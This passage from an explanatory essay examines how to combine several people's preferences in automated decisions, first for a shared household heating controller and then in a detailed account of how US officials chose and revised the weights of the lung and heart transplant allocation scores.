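K ranks first until q drops below about −4.5, and then M does. Maximising the worst-off person's score therefore selects M. Compared with K, M raises Chloe's score from 0.395 to 0.45 and lowers Ben's from 0.69 to 0.45. The rule would still select M if Chloe gained much less. If the controller can divide its time, the same rule selects the division above, which gives everyone 0.459.

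Adding scores requires the installer to compare the sizes of people's gains, but this rule requires him to compare how well off they are. Suppose Ben, with a score of 0.45, is worse off than Chloe is with 0.395. Then Ben is the worst-off person under M, and K becomes the better policy by this rule.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that a small change in q can lead to a very different policy. In the household, changing q from −4 to −5 lowers Ben's score by more than a third. The paper's method computes a small portfolio of policies instead of asking the decision maker to pick a value of q. For every q up to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves at least a chosen fraction α of the best possible W.

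Their algorithm starts with a q so low that W is close to the worst-off person's score, and trains the best policy for that q. It then finds a higher q up to which this policy is still guaranteed to be good enough, trains a new policy there, and repeats until it reaches q = 1. The number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The number of people doesn't appear in this bound, but raising α from 0.6 to 0.9 makes it almost five times as large.

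Kim and colleagues applied the method to a health programme whose staff can contact only some of its participants. With α = 0.6, three policies were enough, and they benefited different age groups and education levels. For every q, the best of the household's four policies is either K or M, and K alone achieves at least 88% of the best W. The installer could therefore reasonably show the household just K and M and let them decide.

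If the controller chooses at random, the household also has to decide whether to apply the formula before or after averaging over the possible draws. Suppose the controller draws one of E, K and V, with the probabilities above, and runs it all winter. If the installer averages each person's score over the draws first, the worst-off person gets 0.459. If he finds the worst-off person's score for each draw and then averages, the result is 0.276. The random draw scores higher than M by the first calculation but far below it by the second. Kim and colleagues' algorithm handles both, and they suggest the second for a policy that runs once and the first for one that runs many times.

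### Voting on whole policies

People could also rank whole policies, but a controller usually has too many possible policies to list on a ballot. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) simulates an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Each warehouse is in a normal, risky or incident state, so there are 243 possible situations, with six possible actions in each. A policy assigns an action to every situation, so the number of possible policies has 190 digits.

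Policies can be ranked by volume instead of by counting. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and all possible descriptions together form a many-sided solid. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies she likes no better. Multiplying all her scores by a positive constant doesn't change these ranks, so the method doesn't need different people's scores to be in the same units.

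Several voting rules can be used to choose a policy. The Borda rule maximises the sum of people's ranks. Approval voting counts how many people rank a policy above some threshold. Under the proportional veto core, for example, 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer more than 40% of the alternatives to it. Quantile fairness selects the policy with the highest minimum rank across all the people.

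Alamdari and colleagues prove that, under quantile fairness, some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are. The solid's centre of gravity is such a policy, because any flat cut through it leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The guarantee is weak because a person could still prefer most other policies, but the best available policy often does better. If the household considers every division of time between E, K and V, the rule selects 35% E, 32% K and 33% V, which each person likes at least as much as 53% of the possible divisions.

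In the warehouse experiment, people cared about different warehouses. Each person's results are scaled from 0 for her worst possible policy to 1 for her best. The inequality column below gives the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The other columns give the geometric mean of people's results, where higher is better.

| Rule | Inequality, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Inequality, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
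|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The test put the first two rules at a disadvantage because the researchers multiplied each person's penalties by a random factor, which those rules took into account, and then removed the factor before judging the results. If the factor had reflected a real difference, such as one company losing far more from an incident than another, the highest-total rule would have been right to respond to it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people's scales are arbitrary, but it doesn't test whether they are arbitrary in practice.

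Measuring by volume is also partly arbitrary, because a programmer who listed the same heating action twice under different names would change the shape of the solid, and possibly everyone's ranks. The ranks also take a lot of computation to estimate, and Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies to do it. They prove that finding the policy that is the favourite of the most people is computationally hard, even approximately, although standard optimisation software can handle moderate cases.

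### Separate weights for separate groups

People who don't have to share a controller don't need a common set of weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that sorts people into clusters and learns a weight vector and a policy for each cluster. People compare pairs of behaviours both overall and on each value. The algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value from the value-by-value comparisons, and each cluster's weights from the overall comparisons.

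The clustering is judged by two measures. Representativeness is the share of a person's comparisons that their cluster's weights predict correctly, averaged over people. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters' weights give different answers, so it is low when some clusters are unnecessary.

Suppose we use the six possible comparisons between the four policies for the building where six residents have Ana's weights, three have Ben's and one has Chloe's. Three clusters have a representativeness of 1 and a conciseness of 0.5. With only two clusters, one for Ana's weights and one for Ben's, the resident with Chloe's weights fits better with Ben's. Conciseness rises to 0.67 and representativeness falls only to 0.95, but half of this resident's comparisons are now wrong. She gets K, which scores 0.395 for her, instead of V, which scores 0.77.

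The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. That is plausible for a heating bill, but less so for a value such as fairness. The method also needs more data about each newcomer than some other methods do, and it can't help Ana, Ben and Chloe, because they share one heating system.

### Choosing from a frontier

The installer could leave the objectives separate, compute the frontier and let the household choose from it. Water planners have good reason to consider this because they often combine many performance measures into one, either by weighting them in advance or by grouping similar ones. Kasprzyk, Reed and Hadka (2015), in *Battling Arrow's Paradox to Discover Robust Water Management Alternatives*, argue that a few concerns can then determine the design without anyone intending it. They base this on Arrow's theorem,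 which doesn't apply directly to weighted sums, but this can still happen when planners combine measures without checking their ranges.

A frontier can easily contain too many options. If the controller divides its time between E, K and V in steps of 5%, there are 231 possible divisions, and none is better than another on every objective. Kim and colleagues object that a full frontier usually takes a lot of computation and gives people no guidance on how to choose. Bergup and colleagues mention an earlier study of the same campus, where stakeholders found the large set of options hard to interpret.

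One study used each stakeholder's preferences to narrow down a set of 691 energy systems. No system was in the top 10% for all 11 stakeholders, and the cheapest one ranked between 50th and 200th for each of them. But every system in anyone's top 10% ran the deep geothermal plant and the recovery of waste heat from the data centre at full capacity. A single combined ranking would not have shown that the stakeholders could agree on those two parts while they were still arguing about heat pumps and boilers.

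Rankings of computed options can also depend on how people define good performance in an uncertain future. Sunkara, Singh and colleagues ranked alternatives for a proposed water transfer by several measures of robustness. Comparing the rankings revealed trade-offs between the people and sectors involved.

A frontier also suits people who can't compare some of the options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let a person answer that the first option is better, that the second is, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. A model with a single score can't represent the last answer, so researchers often discard it. Drago and colleagues fit a separate score for each objective. In their model, "can't compare" becomes more likely the more the objectives conflict over which option is better.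 This makes the fitting harder. They prove that no model with the properties they want gives a convex fitting problem, so a computer may settle on a solution that isn't the best one. Because the method produces several scores, someone still has to choose from a frontier.

### People who discount the future differently

So far, each policy has had one score per objective, regardless of when the benefits came. But people often value later benefits less. A discount factor is the number by which they multiply a benefit's value for each step of delay. If people have different discount factors, a controller with fixed weights can act in a way that suits none of them.

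Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two objectives, work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
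| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so an agent that recalculates every day will always play, which is the worst plan in the table.

The same problem arises when a controller gives weights w_1 and w_2 to two people with discount factors d_1 and d_2. Today, it weights the value of what happens from tomorrow onwards by w_1d_1 for the first person and w_2d_2 for the second. If it uses w_1 and w_2 again tomorrow, it will rank plans differently than it did today unless d_1 = d_2. Pitis starts with premises like Harsanyi's, adds the requirement that plans stay consistent over time, and proves that no fixed weights can meet them all for every combination of discount factors.

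His solution is to multiply each weight by its discount factor after every step. In the example, the weight for play falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weight for work falls from 1 to 0.9. On the second day, working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The controller has to store only one extra number for each objective.

However, the less patient person soon loses almost all influence. After ten steps, the ratio of play's weight to work's has fallen to 0.3% of its initial value. The controller also keeps following the plan it made on the first day, even if people's preferences change. Pitis therefore suggests mixing some of the original or updated weights back in at each step. In a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, a small amount of mixing gives a value of 3.198 under the first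 day's preferences, out of a maximum of 3.200, and the agent still switches to its new preferences after about 50 days.

For a controller that plans one day ahead, differences in discounting will hardly matter. They could matter a great deal if Ben is moving out next year and the household is deciding whether to run the boiler in a way that wears it out. The three could agree on one discount factor. Pitis notes that this would remove the impossibility, but it would overrule somebody's view of how much the future matters.

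### People who expect different futures

Differences in belief cause a similar problem. Critch and Russell describe a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. By each person's own estimate, this deal is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while an equal split is worth 20.

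A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement. It can see the cake's colour before dividing it, and the colour doesn't affect how much either person enjoys cake. With equal weights, the robot will always split the cake, and if one person's weight is above two thirds, that person will always get all of it.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that the robot must instead multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for a split. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that works this way and tested it in a simple environment. When people have the same beliefs,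 their weights all change by the same factor, so fixed weights are enough.

This arrangement has the same problem as the controller that Ana and Chloe wanted only because they expected opposite electricity prices. If they make three such forecasts, each 90% sure, and Ana is right every time, her weight becomes 729 times as large as Chloe's, and Chloe would have to live with stale air because her price forecasts were wrong.

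Critch's argument is strongest when people can refuse to take part. He has in mind countries or companies that might otherwise build competing machines. They are more likely to share one if each expects, given its own beliefs, to do well from it. He also assumes that they already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. That assumption fits housemates less well, because they can look at the same price forecast before they decide.

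### The case for keeping weights

Weights have some advantages that the alternatives lack. With weights, each member of the household has to rate only three swings, and the installer can use the answers to score policies that nobody has thought of yet. If people vote on policies directly, they have to vote again when a new one appears. Under quantile fairness, the installer has to know the whole set of possible policies before he can score any of them.

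People can also check what their weights mean. With Ana's weights, one less uncomfortable hour each week is always worth €1.50 a month. With the power mean at q = 0.2, it is worth €1.50 under M but about €5.40 under E, where comfort is low. That may be closer to how she feels, but it is much harder for her to check. Bergup and colleagues recommend value models with explicit weights for public decisions partly because such models make trade-offs visible.

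Weights often predict choices well too, as they did in Schoemaker and Waid's experiment with college applicants. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has no reason to mind that weights can't select M, because some other policy has a higher weighted total whatever the weights.

The household can keep its weights and add a minimum score for each person. Similarly, when several policies meet their fairness conditions, Alamdari and colleagues choose the one with the highest total score. Suppose nobody's score may fall below 0.40. K has the highest total, but Chloe scores only 0.395 under it. If the controller has to choose a single policy, only M qualifies. If it can divide its time, it can run K and switch to V for about ten hours a month, which would bring Chloe up to 0.40. Ana and Ben would hardly notice.

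## What happened when weights were set for organ allocation in the United States?

Between 2019 and 2023, American officials replaced the rules for allocating donor lungs with a weighted sum. Like the installer, they had to choose the weights, but for a whole country. They collected weights from several sources, found that these differed, and changed them substantially before using them.

### From zones to a score

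When someone donates lungs, a computer ranks the candidates on the waiting list, and the first candidate's hospital gets the first offer. Under the old rules, the ranking depended mainly on six zones around the donor's hospital, the nearest with a radius of 250 nautical miles. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) points out that a candidate 251 miles away who was likely to die soon ranked below a much healthier one just inside the circle. Candidates in the same zone with the same age group and blood-type match were ranked by their lung allocation score. It ran from 0 to 100 and combined expected survival over the next year without a transplant with expected survival in the first year after one, counting the former twice as much.

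The new composite allocation score has no zones. Each candidate gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each of six attributes, and the score is the weighted sum of these ratings. The attributes are:

- **Medical urgency:** how soon the candidate is likely to die without a transplant.
- **Post-transplant survival:** how long the candidate is likely to live after one.
- **Candidate biology:** how few donors would be compatible, given the candidate's blood type, height and antibodies.
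- **Age:** whether the candidate is under 18.
- **Prior living donor:** whether the candidate once donated an organ.
- **Placement efficiency:** how close the candidate's hospital is to the donor's, and how cheaply the lungs can get there.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which maintains the national waiting list, let its lung committee, whose volunteer members included clinicians and patients, choose the weights.

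### Three sets of weights

By October 2020 the committee had three sets to compare. Analysts had inferred one from the old rules. The other two came from AHP exercises, one for the committee's own members and one open to the whole transplant community. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, set them side by side:

| Attribute | Old rules | Committee | Community |
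|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Post-transplant survival | 3% | 10% | 19% |
| Candidate biology | 5% | 10% (probably 19%) | 18% |
| Age | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| Prior living donor | – | 9% | 11% |
| Proximity or placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% |

The committee's weights in Alcorn's table add up to only 91%, probably because biology's 10% is a misprint for 19%. Alcorn also reports that the committee gave 54% to equity, which covers biology, age and prior donation, and 46% to utility, which covers the rest. The three utility weights do add up to 46%, but the equity weights add up to 54% only if biology has 19%. The table also ranks biology above post-transplant survival, although both are listed at 10%. The community's weights add up to 98%, which rounding could explain.

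Stewart and colleagues got the 81% for proximity by inferring the old rules' weights from the rankings they produced, much as one would infer a person's weights from choices. They fitted a weighted sum to 6,466 of these rankings, all for adult donors in 2018. Each point of the lung allocation score added 0.040 to a candidate's total, and each nautical mile subtracted 0.007. They then multiplied each figure by its attribute's range. The lung allocation score went up to 96, which gave a span of 3.8, and distance ran from 0 to 4,415 nautical miles, which gave a span of 30.9. Blood type and age added 2.0 and 1.6, so proximity's share was 30.9 out of 38.4.

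Alcorn warns that 4,415 miles might be infeasible. If the range stops at 1,000 miles, the same model gives proximity a weight of 48%. If it stops at 500 miles, the weight is 32%, slightly less than the weight on the lung allocation score. The weight on proximity changes with the range even though the rules stay the same, just as Ana's weight on cost should.

The 0.007 is a blend of two extremes. Under the old rules, an extra mile made no difference inside a zone but outweighed any difference in urgency at the boundary, which no weighted sum can reproduce. The fitted score still ranked candidates much as the rules did, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.80, but it put someone 251 miles away with a lung allocation score of 90 ahead of someone 200 miles away with a score of 50.

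### Who answered, and how they counted

The community exercise had 196 participants, who took eight minutes on average. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of them and patients 31%, according to the minutes of the committee's meeting on 15 October (OPTN, 2020). A committee member in the Washington area had encouraged patients there to take part, so many of the patients came from that area. Only 5%, or about ten people, described themselves as general public or "other".

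Alcorn tallied their answers in two ways. The first counted every participant equally, which favoured the hospital professionals because so many of them took part. The second, used for the figures in the table, gave each of six groups the same influence. About eight specialists from tissue-matching laboratories then counted for as much as about 86 hospital professionals, so each specialist had roughly eleven times the influence of a hospital professional.

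Counting each group equally also gives unusual opinions more influence. Staff of the organisations that recover organs from donors ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. Equal counting gave these staff a sixth of the tally, although they were only 9% of the participants. OPTN's minutes suggest that the staff were thinking of kidneys, since prior living donors already get priority for them.

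The sharpest disagreement was over how to weigh urgency against post-transplant survival. Considering only those two attributes, the old rules split the weight 67:33 between urgency and survival, the committee about 75:25, hospital professionals 56:44, and the general public 36:64. The general public's figure comes from about ten people, so it is weak evidence of what Americans want.

Participants may also have been answering different questions. The exercise defined post-transplant survival as surviving one year, but several participants wrote comments about longer periods. Committee members said they had answered about one year and would have answered differently about long-term survival. The committee's chair thought one-year survival was a poor way to tell candidates apart, because almost everyone survives that long.

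### What the weights would do

On 21 October, staff showed the committee the trade-offs that the three sets of weights implied, which they called exchange rates. The table gives the main ones from that meeting's minutes, published by OPTN (2020), as the distance in nautical miles that counts as much as each change:

| Change in the candidate | Old rules | Committee | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
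| One day less expected survival without a transplant | 1.2 | 47 | 27 |
| One day more expected survival after a transplant | 0.6 | 17 | 30 |
| One more point on the lung allocation score | 5.7 | 243 | 184 |

The long range therefore inflated the 81%, but it didn't cause the disagreement. The exchange rates, which are not shares of a total, still differ by a factor of more than 20 between the old rules and the AHP results.

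It is less clear whether anyone wanted to send lungs 243 miles further for a single point. Participants had compared the importance of attributes on a scale from 1 to 9, using questions that gave no figures in miles or days. One member called the exchange rates for distance unsettling and said that including numbers in the questions would have changed the answers. Staff had considered asking about detailed scenarios instead, but believed that this worked less well with patients.

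Two days later, after seeing the exchange rates and discussing the pairs of attributes, the members repeated the exercise. The weight on placement efficiency fell from 9% to 6%, although it might have been expected to rise after those steps. The staff were surprised and pointed out that, at a weight of 6%, lungs would cross the country for a difference of 15 points on the lung allocation score (OPTN, 2020, minutes of 23 October).

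Some members had also tried to weight urgency and post-transplant survival equally, and others had aimed for 1.5 to 1, but the result was 2.2 to 1. Staff explained that AHP uses all the comparisons at once, so the answer about one pair doesn't fix the ratio between its weights. Informal polls from 21 October suggest why the ratio was higher than these members intended. Members preferred biology to post-transplant survival by 18 to 0, with one calling them equal, and urgency to biology by 8 to 0, with five calling them equal. Someone who gives both of those answers ends up with urgency weighted well above survival, even if they call the two equal when comparing them directly.

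The committee then changed the scales. The minutes of 19 November (OPTN, 2020) describe an S-shaped scale for proximity. All candidates within driving distance get the same score, which drops by 15% where the surgical team would have to fly and falls towards zero around a midpoint of 1,500 miles. The committee also curved the scale for urgency, because the difference between 25 and 50 days of expected survival mattered more to members than that between 250 and 275. These changes were sensible, but they came after the second AHP exercise, so the 6% was an answer given before the new scale existed.

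How much the weight on biology helps a candidate depends on the shape of the curve that assigns the points. Members wanted to help candidates whose antibodies rule out almost every donor, and a steep curve does that by reserving most of the points for extreme cases. But no blood type rules out that many donors. Candidates with type O are incompatible with about half of all donors, so a steep curve gives them few points, even if the weight on biology stays the same.

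### Choosing weights by their results

The committee asked for simulations of four sets of weights, some of them deliberately extreme. One set gave proximity 40% of the weight, and another gave biology 40%. OPTN committees usually worked this way, proposing a policy, looking at the simulated results and revising it.

Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, reversed the procedure with software that searches for weights that would produce the results a user wants. In one example, the user asks for as few deaths as possible, a median transport distance of no more than 200 miles, and a transplant rate for young children at least as high as the existing one. The weights the software found reduced simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

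For placement efficiency, they plotted simulated deaths on the waiting list against distance. Lowering the weight below about 10% made lungs travel further and saved hardly any more people, while raising it above 10% increased deaths quickly. The committee chose 10%. For biology, they compared 10,000 random sets of weights and found that a higher weight helped type O candidates but hurt candidates with other blood types. The committee chose 15% and assigned a third of that to blood type.

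In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (2022), Valapour, Lehr and colleagues simulated two years of transplants under six sets of weights. All six sets gave 15% of the weight to biology, 20% to age and 5% to prior donors. The table shows the number of deaths on the waiting list under each set. Under the old rules, the number was 435.

| Placement efficiency | Urgency and survival weighted 1:1 | Urgency and survival weighted 2:1 |
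|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The best and worst of the six sets of weights differ by 49 deaths, but even the worst has 155 fewer deaths than the old rules. Within this range, the exact weights mattered less than replacing the old rules. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from removing the zones, because all six sets also gave more priority to children and to candidates who are hard to match.

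Some groups would receive a smaller share of transplants under the new rules. In the simulations, the share going to people aged 65 or over fell from 36% to between 30 and 33%, though their deaths on the waiting list also fell.

### The adopted weights

The new policy took effect on 9 March 2023. The next table compares its weights with the committee's second AHP result. Papalexopoulos and colleagues report adopted weights of 10% for placement efficiency and 15% for biology. The other adopted weights in the table are based on the assumption that the policy used the simulated 1:1 set with those two weights.

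| Attribute | Second AHP | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 29% | 25% |
| Post-transplant survival | 13% | 25% |
| Candidate biology | 17% | 15% |
| Age | 31% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | 4% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 6% | 10% |

Between the two columns, 17 percentage points of weight moved from some attributes to others. The adopted weights are closer to the community's, differing by about 12 points. Both comparisons are rough because the scales also changed. For instance, post-transplant survival now covers five years instead of one.

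If the committee had only wanted to prevent deaths on the waiting list, it would have weighted urgency and survival 2:1, which led to 29 fewer deaths in the simulation than 1:1. The 1:1 weighting gave more transplants to the people likely to live longest afterwards. The committee could use the simulation to estimate roughly how many more people would die waiting under 1:1, but the members still had to decide whether the benefit justified those deaths.

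OPTN intended to hold AHP exercises for every type of organ. In October 2026, hearts were still allocated under the older kind of rules, with 68 priority tiers, and a composite score for them was under consideration.

### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

In the AHP exercises, participants judged what should count when a computer ranks patients. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who wants fewer people to die has no way of knowing that 10% is a good weight for placement efficiency, and the lung committee learned this only from simulations. For their heart study, they therefore asked people what the whole system should achieve and used a computer to find a way of ranking patients.

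In one survey question, option A gains 9.7 years of life per donor heart and option B gains 10.4. Among patients who don't get a transplant, 53.5% survive a year on the waiting list under A and 67.4% under B. But 62.6% of patients from deprived areas get a transplant under A, compared with 57.2% under B. Respondents also saw the overall transplant rate, the rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the average distance a heart travels. They could pick an option or answer "too close to call".

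The software chooses each question based on the earlier answers. It keeps track of all the weight vectors that fit those answers, picks one near the middle, and constructs two options that would be equally good under it. Whichever option the person prefers, the answer rules out a large part of the remaining vectors. This works quickly at first but can stall, so after 30 questions the software switches to a second procedure if necessary. That procedure starts from a fine grid of possible weight vectors, has the person sort a small sample of options by comparing them in pairs, and rules out the vectors that don't fit that order. Repeating this brings the estimate within a fixed distance of the person's true weights if the person's answers are consistent.

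The study's 26 respondents needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. They were recruited through academic communities; 14 had doctorates, and 16 were 35 or younger. The researchers excluded another 22 people, who gave up after about eight questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues compare the size of their sample with the number of large heart transplant centres in the United States, but a similar size does not make the sample representative of those centres.

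Each respondent then answered ten more questions, chosen at random, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly. The figure was 80.0% when answers of "too close to call" were excluded. It rose to 91.2% when the researchers also counted wrong predictions as correct if the two options' scores differed by no more than 0.1.

They also checked whether people were using a more complicated rule than a weighted sum. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers used language models to predict their answers from the explanations and earlier choices. The best model got 79.2% right, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum, a difference of four answers out of 130. This gives no sign of a more complicated rule, but a test this small could easily have missed one.

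### What does 95% measure?

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained a neural network to allocate hearts accordingly, using data from January to March 2019. They then simulated allocation from April to December. The hindsight optimum in the table is the best allocation someone could make if they knew in advance which donors and patients would arrive.

| Outcome | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Current rules | New policy | Hindsight optimum |
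|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, deprived areas | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 | 322 |
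| Weighted score | | | 0.308 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

The new policy reaches 95% of the optimum's score, and the current rules reach 66%. Both percentages are calculated with the respondents' mean weights. They show that the network scores well on those weights, but a network trained on someone else's weights could score just as well on its own. The comparison also puts the current rules at a disadvantage, because nobody designed them to maximise this score.

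The percentages also depend on where each scale starts. The scale for survival on the waiting list runs from 50% to 100%. If it started at 0%, with each percentage point worth as much as before, the current rules would reach 79% of the optimum and the new policy 97%, although no patient's treatment would change. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current rules and the optimum wherever the scales start, so the share of the gap closed is a better measure.

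About nine tenths of the improvement comes from life years gained. A policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most predicted life years, and ignores the other five outcomes, reaches 92% of the optimum and closes 77% of the gap. Survival on the waiting list has the second-largest weight but barely affects the comparison, because it only varies from 87.3% to 87.6% across the policies, while respondents had weighted a range from 50% to 100%.

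The range for life years also didn't match what policies can achieve. It ran from 5 to 22, while the current rules achieve 4.53 and the best policies about 10. The gains in life years are predictions from a statistical model, so a policy that selects patients with high predicted gains will seem better than it is wherever the model overestimates them.

The mean weights don't show how much respondents disagreed. The weight on survival on the waiting list had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so some respondents cared about survival far more than others. This disagreement probably matters little for the choice between the current rules and the new policy. The new policy is better on everything except distance, so only someone who cared about distance and hardly at all about life years would be likely to reject it. The disagreement would matter much more if the government had to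 choose between two policies that saved different people.

### Decisions or outcomes?

Weights on outcomes have the practical advantage that they can stay the same when circumstances change. If machines made it safe to transport organs for longer, a committee would have to reconsider the weight on proximity in a composite score. With weights on outcomes, a computer could look for a better policy without asking anyone for new weights.

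But the computer needs an accurate simulator. The lung simulations predicted which offers hospitals would accept from those they had accepted in the past, and new rules can change what hospitals accept. A policy optimised for outcomes would depend on the same kind of prediction.

People also have views about who has a claim to an organ, which aren't outcomes of the sort the heart study listed. Several lung committee members favoured children over adults who would live longer after a transplant, because the children had lived so few years. One member asked why donating an organ should earn priority when adopting a child doesn't. The researchers could add a transplant rate for each group, but they would first have to know which groups people thought deserved their own rate.

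Patients may also want to know what determined their position on the list. With the composite score, a hospital can tell patients how many points they got from each attribute. A position under the heart policy is much harder to explain, because the policy adds a neural network's output to each patient's predicted life years.

The two kinds of question are easier to combine than the debate over them suggests. The lung committee started with AHP, then used simulated results to set the final weights for placement efficiency and biology. Neither project asked the same people both kinds of question. If researchers did, they could calculate the composite score that best achieves the outcomes each person asked for and compare its weights with the ones that person gave directly.
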